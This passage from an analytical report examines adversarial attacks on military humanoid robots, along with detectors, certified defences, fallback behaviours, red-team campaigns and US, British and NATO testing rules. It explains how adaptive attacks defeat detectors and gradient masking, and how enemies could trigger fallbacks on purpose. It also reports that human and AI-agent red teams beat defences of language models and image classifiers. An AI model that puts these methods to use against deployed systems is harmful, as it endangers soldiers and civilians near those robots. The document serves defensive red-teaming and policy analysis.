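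Earlier detectors have a poor record. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past all ten of the detectors they examined by using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In 2021 Florian Tramèr showed that a detector that works against every change up to a certain size could be used to build a classifier that resists changes half as large, although the classifier might be too slow to run in practice. Designing such a detector is therefore nearly as hard as designing a robust classifier, so these failures may be hard to avoid.

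The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Tramèr's result is about an attacker who can try everything, while Anderson and Shumailov want an alarm that catches many attacks and makes the robot more careful. A detector probably helps against an enemy who reuses a known pattern or has never seen the robot's software. It would help much less against an enemy who has copied the software, including the detector, especially if every robot uses the same forbidden patterns.

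Even a mediocre detector can be useful when responding to an alarm causes little disruption. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025), Malone, Claxton and colleagues studied software that works out a robot's position by matching its camera image to stored pictures of the route. They used images from an office and a campus, and they simulated detectors that caught 75 per cent of attacks but also flagged 25 per cent of unaltered images. The robot ignored flagged positions and changed speed if alarms became frequent. This cut the average position error by about half. With one matching method in the office, the average fell from 60 to 25 centimetres, although the largest error stayed at about 35 metres.

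The experiment made attacks more likely at one speed than at the other, so changing speed was bound to help. It shows how much a detector with those error rates would help, but not that anyone has built one.

### The cost of false alarms

A robot that checks its camera images ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1 per cent of attack-free images cause an alarm, it gets 36 false alarms an hour. If it crouches for 20 seconds after each one, it spends 12 minutes of every hour crouching. At ten checks a second, the detectors that Malone and colleagues simulated would give 9,000 false alarms an hour. That is tolerable if the robot only ignores one position reading after each alarm, but unworkable if it crouches.

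Real attacks would be rare compared with false alarms. If an enemy attacks once in ten hours of patrol and the detector catches it, the detector will have raised one real alarm and 360 false ones.

The usual remedy is to stop the robot only after several alarms in a row. This is less effective when false alarms come in runs, as they tend to because consecutive images look much alike. If errors in different images were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But if each false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, the 36 false alarms an hour arrive in about 18 groups. Four or five of those groups contain at least three alarms, so the robot would still stop four or five times an hour.

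Waiting for the third alarm also delays the response by a fifth of a second, and in that time a falling robot can double how far it overhangs its feet. A check that protects balance therefore has to react faster than one that protects a route.

### Proofs that an attack will fail

Certified robustness replaces the alarm with a proof that no change within a stated bound can alter the network's output. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put on a firm footing in 2019, is the best-known method for large networks. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common answer. If the top class has a probability of at least *p* under noise of strength σ, no change smaller than

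radius = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter that answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.58.

The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The clouds around the original and altered images overlap so much that a class assigned to 99 per cent of the copies in the first must still be assigned to a large share of those in the second. In this example, a change of size 0.25 can lower that share to 91 per cent at worst, and a change must be at least 0.58 to lower it to 50 per cent.

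Colour values here run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.58, the guaranteed radius, spread evenly over all the colour values alters each by less than half a step on the 255-step brightness scale. The guarantee doesn't cover changing a single colour value from 0 to 1, which is a change of size 1. Altering every value in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by half the range is a change of size 43, about 75 times the radius.

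More noise widens the radius but hides detail that the network needs. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues tried on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, at most 49 per cent of pictures were both correctly classified and certified against changes of 0.5. The method is also slow, because establishing a probability of 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence takes nearly 700 noisy copies of each image, even if the network gives the same answer for all of them. Ten images a second would require about 7,000 passes through the network every second.

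Certified patch defences assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but can change it by any amount. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed one in 2020 that classifies many narrow vertical bands of the image separately and counts their votes. Suppose there are 224 overlapping bands, each 20 pixels wide. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 69 of them. If "person" beats "background" by 190 votes to 34, the patch can't reverse the result, because switching 69 votes would reduce the 156-vote margin by only 138. A vote of 150 to 74 has no such guarantee, because the margin is 76.

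PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, covers different parts of an image in turn and checks whether the classifier's answers agree. On ImageNet, it correctly classified 84 per cent of unaltered images and guaranteed a correct answer for 62 per cent against any square patch covering 2 per cent of the image.

Against printed attacks, this is a real advance over smoothing, but it depends on the patch staying small. With the camera from the earlier examples, a poster 1 metre across covers 2 per cent of the image at just under 6 metres, and more as the robot gets closer. Patterned clothing may cover almost all of the person the robot is trying to recognise. Each guarantee also applies only to one label for one image. Li and colleagues still list certified robustness for a robot's whole sequence of movements as an open problem.

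### What a humanoid can fall back to

When a check raises an alarm, the robot needs a safer behaviour to switch to. Anderson and Shumailov note that some countries require a confused self-driving car to slow down and stop in its lane. But a biped falls over if it cuts its power, and it may be shot or captured if it freezes in the open.

A drone can also ignore a sensor that is under attack and steer by predictions from a physical model. In *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025), this worked slightly better when the drone also kept using its unaffected sensors. Predictions are less useful for balance. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that, on a simulated cart balancing a pole, methods that relied on a filter's predictions got worse when attacks lasted longer or affected several sensors.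 A humanoid that balanced on predictions alone, with an initial error of 0.1 degrees, would tip over in about a second.

| Fallback | Best used when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stable crouch | Tilt readings are suspect | The robot can't leave or defend itself |
| Simpler controller | The camera or ground map is suspect | It still needs honest tilt readings |
| Withdrawal | Recognition is suspect but balance is sound | An enemy can predict the route |
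| Locked weapon | Anything is suspect | Nearby soldiers lose its support |

A crouch is safe only if the robot stays up without power, so it has to sit, or kneel with its hands on the ground. If its centre of mass is then 40 centimetres high and its base extends 25 centimetres to each side, it would have to tip by 32 degrees to fall over, compared with just over 3 degrees when it stands on one foot. False tilt readings then matter much less, because the robot is stable. But it has to keep its balance while getting into this position, and a staircase may not have enough room.

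A simpler controller could have the robot walk slowly without the camera or the map, feeling for the ground with its feet. Engineers have used this idea in other machines since the 1990s. A simple, well-tested controller takes over before the complex one reaches a state the simple one can't recover from. On a robot under attack, though, the software uses the same readings the attacker may have falsified to decide when to switch. Learned attacks can also work against conventional controllers, as they did on the simulated Unitree A1.

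Withdrawal gets the robot away from whatever caused the alarm. It seems most useful against a poster or a strange object, because the robot has just walked the route back and has images of it. If the robot has a false estimate of its position, it may withdraw in the wrong direction.

Locking the weapon is the easiest fallback because it doesn't affect balance and the robot can combine it with any other fallback. The lock should need a continuous signal to stay open, so that a crash or a lost connection closes it, even if an operator has already approved a shot.

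### Setting off the fallback on purpose

In what Anderson and Shumailov call "stress jamming", an enemy abuses these defences by filling an area with adversarial inputs to force machines into their degraded modes. He only has to trigger the detector, not fool the recognition network, and a sensitive detector may react to any sufficiently odd picture. He could hang posters along a street, watch which ones make the robots crouch, and then put one of those in the doorway where he wants the next robot to stop.

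Lowering the alarm threshold leaves less room for slow drifts but makes the fallback easier to trigger, and raising it does the reverse, so adjusting the threshold can't solve both problems. It seems better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After one odd image, the robot could lock its weapon and look again from another angle. If the alarm continued, it could walk more slowly, crouching only if its balance readings disagreed with one another. A poster can't cause that disagreement, but an attacker with access to the robot's software could.

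Armies could also vary the response, so that an enemy who has seen one robot back away from a poster can't be sure what the next will do. But this also makes the robots harder for their own side to predict, which is a problem for soldiers who have to walk behind them. Triggering only the weapon lock deprives the army of one robot's firepower for a few minutes, whereas an enemy who can make the robot sit down in a doorway may capture it and a copy of its neural networks.

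## Red-teaming and testing before a robot is fielded

Developers can look for a robot's weaknesses before an enemy does by red-teaming it, which means having a group play the enemy and try to make the robot fail. The red team chooses the conditions in which the robot is most likely to fail, whereas an ordinary test checks whether it does its job in the conditions its designers expect.

### How a campaign runs

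No standard red-team procedure for humanoids appears to exist, but the studies of ANYmal and of Go programs suggest a workable order for the steps. Suppose the robot has to carry boxes up a staircase to soldiers.

Before testing begins, the red team should write down the threat model and what counts as a failure. Otherwise a developer could dismiss a failure afterwards by calling the attack unrealistic. The attacker might be an enemy who has held a building for a week and can hang posters and other objects on its walls but can't touch the robot's software, or an intruder who can shift the robot's tilt readings by up to 3 degrees. Each attacker needs a separate test campaign, because a robot that isn't fooled by posters may still fall when its tilt readings are false.

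Next the team searches for failures in simulation, usually by training an adversary against a copy of the robot's software. It should train several adversaries from different starting points, since those in Go that started from the last successful attack tended to find variations of it. When an attack works, the team shortens it and reduces the errors it introduces until it stops working. Engineers can use the smallest version that still topples the robot to see where the robot's safety margin is small and how small it is.

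The team then repeats the attacks on a real robot, with a safety line to catch it. The team should also try some attacks that failed in simulation, because they may still work on hardware, as the projected images in *Phantom Menace* did.

Fixing a flaw doesn't always require retraining. For example, if a false map of the stairs makes the robot fall, a rule that it must feel for each step with its foot may work better and cost less than retraining.

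Finally, as in the ANYmal study, the team tests the repaired robot against a new adversary, preferably one trained by people who did not design the repair. The team also reruns the old attacks and the ordinary tests to check that the repair has not damaged anything else.

A red-teaming campaign has no natural end, because another search might always find a new weakness. The effort needed to find each one is probably the best guide to when to stop. If the first weakness took eight hours of computing to find and the fourth took 5,000, the repairs have made weaknesses harder to find, though a well-funded enemy could still find a fifth.

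### What computers, people and exercises find

Automated search works best when an attack consists of many small, quick decisions, which is probably why the learned adversary did much better than the volunteers against the simulated ANYmal. But the search can find only attacks that the threat model includes. If the adversary controls only pushes, the search will not find tactics such as hiding under a cardboard box, which two US Marines did in Paul Scharre's account.

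People are better at finding attacks that nobody has listed. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study of defences for language models by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, included a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Together, the contestants beat every defence they faced, including some that had resisted automated attacks fairly well. The targets were chatbots, but VLA models also take instructions in words, so people may be good at finding commands and signs that mislead these models.

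AI agents can do some of the red-teaming. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break published image defences without help. One agent broke 75 per cent of the defences that had been simplified into exercises, but only 13 per cent of those in researchers' original code. Newer models are much more capable, and in 2026 AI coding agents wrote the programs that toppled a simulated G1. A red team should assume that the enemy can use similar agents.

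Field exercises reveal failures that involve more than the robot's software. Mud on a lens may set off the attack detector, or an operator may approve a target without looking because the last 20 alarms were false. But exercises produce few trials. A team that completes 20 runs a day will have 140 after a week. Even if the robot never fails in those runs, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate in those conditions is below 2.1 per cent.

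### What 1,000 successful trials prove

The same calculation applies to any series of independent trials without a failure. If a robot falls with probability *p* on each walk, it completes *n* walks without a fall with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

A robot that completes 1,000 test walks without a fall could still have a failure rate of up to 0.299 per cent, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one fall. At that rate, a fleet of 100 robots, each making ten walks a day, would have about three falls a day. To show that a robot falls less than once in 100,000 walks, a tester would need about 300,000 walks without a fall. At ten minutes each, these would take one robot 5.7 years of continuous walking, so developers do most of this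 testing in simulation.

The bound also holds only for random disturbances like those in the test, not for ones that an enemy chooses.

The swaying robot from the section on balance attacks falls only if all 22 pushes go the way its body is already swinging. Of the roughly 4.2 million possible sequences of left and right pushes, only two topple it. A tester who tries 1,000 sequences at random has about a one in 2,100 chance of finding either. For a 95 per cent chance, the tester would need to try about 6.3 million random sequences.

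A tester who searches for a fall needs at most 44 short simulations to find one. Before each push, he simulates both directions from the same position and keeps the one that makes the robot lean further. The robot falls after 22 pushes. The random tester accurately reported no falls in 1,000 trials of the same robot.

Failed searches are also limited evidence that a robot can withstand attack. Suppose a team trains five adversaries independently and none of them topples the robot. By the same formula, the team can conclude only that this kind of search succeeds less than 45 per cent of the time, and an enemy might use a different kind.

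### Why defences fail against adaptive attacks

A new adversary testing a repair must also design its attack with that repair in mind. Many published defences looked strong until someone tried this kind of attack, known as an adaptive attack.

A common reason a weak defence passes its developer's tests is that it hides the gradient but leaves the weakness in place. Suppose the software rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing it to the recognition network. Most tiny changes to a pixel disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore fails, and the developer wrongly concludes that the defence works.

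An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if it weren't there. If he changes every value in the picture by 8, about half of them cross a rounding boundary and move by 16, so on average the rounded picture changes as much as the unrounded one.

Attackers have similar answers to other defences. If the software alters each image at random, they average the gradient over many random versions. If it includes a detector, they solve

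maximise *L*( *f*(*x* + δ), *y* ) − λ *D*(*x* + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where *D* is the detector's alarm score and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. He can raise λ until the detector stays silent.

Several groups have re-examined published defences in this way. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a standard set of strong attacks on many image classifiers, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each defence they studied. Nasr and colleagues did the same for language models.

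| Review | Defences tested | Result of the stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | Beat 6 completely and 1 partly |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | More than 50 classifiers | Robust accuracy lower than claimed for all but one |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | Beat all 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12, for language models | Beat most more than 90% of the time |

These counts don't give the failure rate of defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences partly because they were instructive. More worryingly, the designers had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves. It seems hard to attack your own work with enough determination, which is a good argument for a separate red team.

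Adversarial training has a better record. Both defences that survived the 2018 review used it. The hardened VLA models tested in 2026 were also still partly protected against new patches.

### GARD

DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to stop only particular attacks, and the programme sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack. The programme also aimed to replace simplistic measures of robustness with tests based on realistic scenarios.

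GARD's most visible results are public tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library that covers deceptive inputs, poisoned training data and model theft. Armory uses the library to test defences against known attacks and lets researchers change the scenario (DARPA, 2021). APRICOT is a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. Google Research contributed "test dummies", sample defences that researchers can practise breaking.

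These tools make experiments repeatable, so a developer can check whether an update has brought back an old weakness. However, a high score against Armory's known attacks doesn't replace testing with an adaptive attack, and GARD's scenarios did not focus on legged robots. DARPA had passed the programme's technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

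### SABER

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, focuses on attacks. DARPA's *SABER* acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The programme therefore aims to build a model red team and use it on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with four stages and repeated exercises.

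According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each SABER exercise lasts at least seven days, and the first mainly measures how the systems perform before the red team has developed its methods. Contractors invent the attacks, one contractor combines them into a toolkit, and a government team carries them out. The attacks can use printed patches, electronic interference or a break-in, as long as they affect the AI.

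SABER's design avoids several weaknesses of laboratory studies. The red team will work at four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means knowing almost nothing about the system, and must consider several sensors together. DARPA will also measure how much computing the attacks need, test poisoned training data, vary how conspicuous the attacks are, and measure their effect on a human supervisor's decisions as well as on the machine. In its 2022 study of operational feasibility, RAND doubted that attacks would work under such conditions, and SABER could provide much better evidence either way.

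The DARPA programme will provide less information about humanoids. It concentrates on small models that classify or detect things, and DARPA told a bidder that foundation models and language-driven systems were excluded, which seems to rule out vision-language-action (VLA) models. None of the announced targets walks, so the exercises won't show how a false tilt reading affects a biped. Improving the defences is also outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders.

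In a question to DARPA, one bidder named a vehicle from RACER, the programme behind the Fort Knox test, as the ground target, and DARPA did not dispute this in its answer. The Army may therefore learn more about those vehicles' weaknesses than the public accounts of the Fort Knox test reveal. DARPA accepted proposals until May 2025, so the programme being bid for is probably still running. DARPA has published no results from it and may never publish many, because participants need security clearance and DARPA must approve any paper.

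### British and NATO efforts

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence and makes project teams responsible for managing risk throughout a system's life. In the same month, the government announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research, with £8.22 million of initial funding, to study threats both to and from AI.

NATO's July 2024 revision of its AI strategy called for an alliance-wide network for testing and verifying AI. Such a network would make sense for humanoids, because allies may buy the same robot and would otherwise each have to find the same weaknesses. Neither Britain nor NATO appears to have published an adversarial test of a military humanoid.

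### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its first edition, issued in 2012, required realistic testing to ensure that such weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The 2023 edition keeps the requirement and specifies adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

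This wording covers adversarial attacks, but it doesn't specify how hard a tester must search for them. A programme could test only against soldiers hiding behind bushes, or it could spend a month training adversaries. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. A developer might also argue that an optimised pattern isn't a "practicable" countermeasure, but that would be hard to defend for a robot that enters buildings the enemy has prepared.

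The directive covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it would apply to an armed humanoid that fires only with a person's approval. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so a Phantom that carries boxes falls outside it, even if it weighs 80 kilograms and walks among soldiers. This boundary is awkward for humanoids because a soldier can arm a robot that has fingers by handing it a gun, whereas engineers have to mount one on a wheeled robot.

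President Trump has ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which made the update due on 3 September. No revised edition appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine.

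The same memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It includes adversarial attacks in its definition of AI incident response, but defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". A developer could meet that definition by testing with random disturbances alone, so it matters whether the new methods also require testers to search deliberately for attacks that work.

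The Defense Science Board (2024) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks a system against its design requirements, from operational testing, which checks how well it works in use. The Pentagon issued an instruction on operational testing in December 2024, with a companion manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These general rules can also apply to an unarmed humanoid if the Pentagon buys it through a programme they cover. No published American, British or NATO requirement appears to deal specifically with adversarial attacks on humanoids.

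Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's responsible AI principles. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six projects had identified risks in operational use. Officials from four said their projects' requirements did not match the principles, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps manage education on the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

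### Legal review of new weapons

A separate legal review assesses whether a new weapon would break international law. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including Britain, to carry out such reviews. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires them. Congress also added provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons to the defence act for 2026, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

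Lawyers who review a weapon normally consider how an army expects to use it. For a humanoid that clears buildings, this should include use against an enemy who tries to deceive it. If a cheap poster makes the robot label civilians as hostile, the lawyers need to know, because the law forbids weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. They can find out only if a red team has tested for this weakness. The published rules do not seem to require the review to include red-team results.

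The Pentagon is also trying to shorten some approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum under which lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. The memorandum doesn't cover humanoids, and a similar limit for them would be risky unless the required information had to include an adversarial test.

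### When an update calls for new tests

A humanoid's software will change often. According to the Congressional Research Service, Directive 3000.09 requires new testing after a change to a weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning. ExecutiveGov reports that the Pentagon's February 2026 manual on cyber testing also covers updates after deployment, but the manual concerns break-ins and recovery from them more than adversarial patterns on walls.

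The counter-drone memorandum instead bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This test works well for a change to a bracket or a battery, whose effects an engineer can usually trace, but it is harder to apply to a neural network. Training a VLA model on one new task can alter weights that every other task uses, so a robot that has learned to open a gate may also have become easier to deceive when climbing stairs.

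It therefore seems sensible to treat any change to a network's weights as significant until tests show otherwise. The developer could rerun every stored attack in simulation after each update, which needs little staff time, and train a new adversary whenever the changed network affects balance, recognition or movement. The same applies to hardware changes, because a heavier battery raises or lowers the centre of mass, and a new camera may resolve a pattern that the old one blurred.

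Frequent learning would make even this arrangement hard to maintain. If robots can learn from as few demonstrations as Foundation claims, a unit might teach them something new every week. If a full red-team campaign took a month, robots that were updated immediately would always be running software that no red team had fully tested. The army would have to release new skills in tested batches, or let soldiers use robots when only an earlier version of the software had passed.
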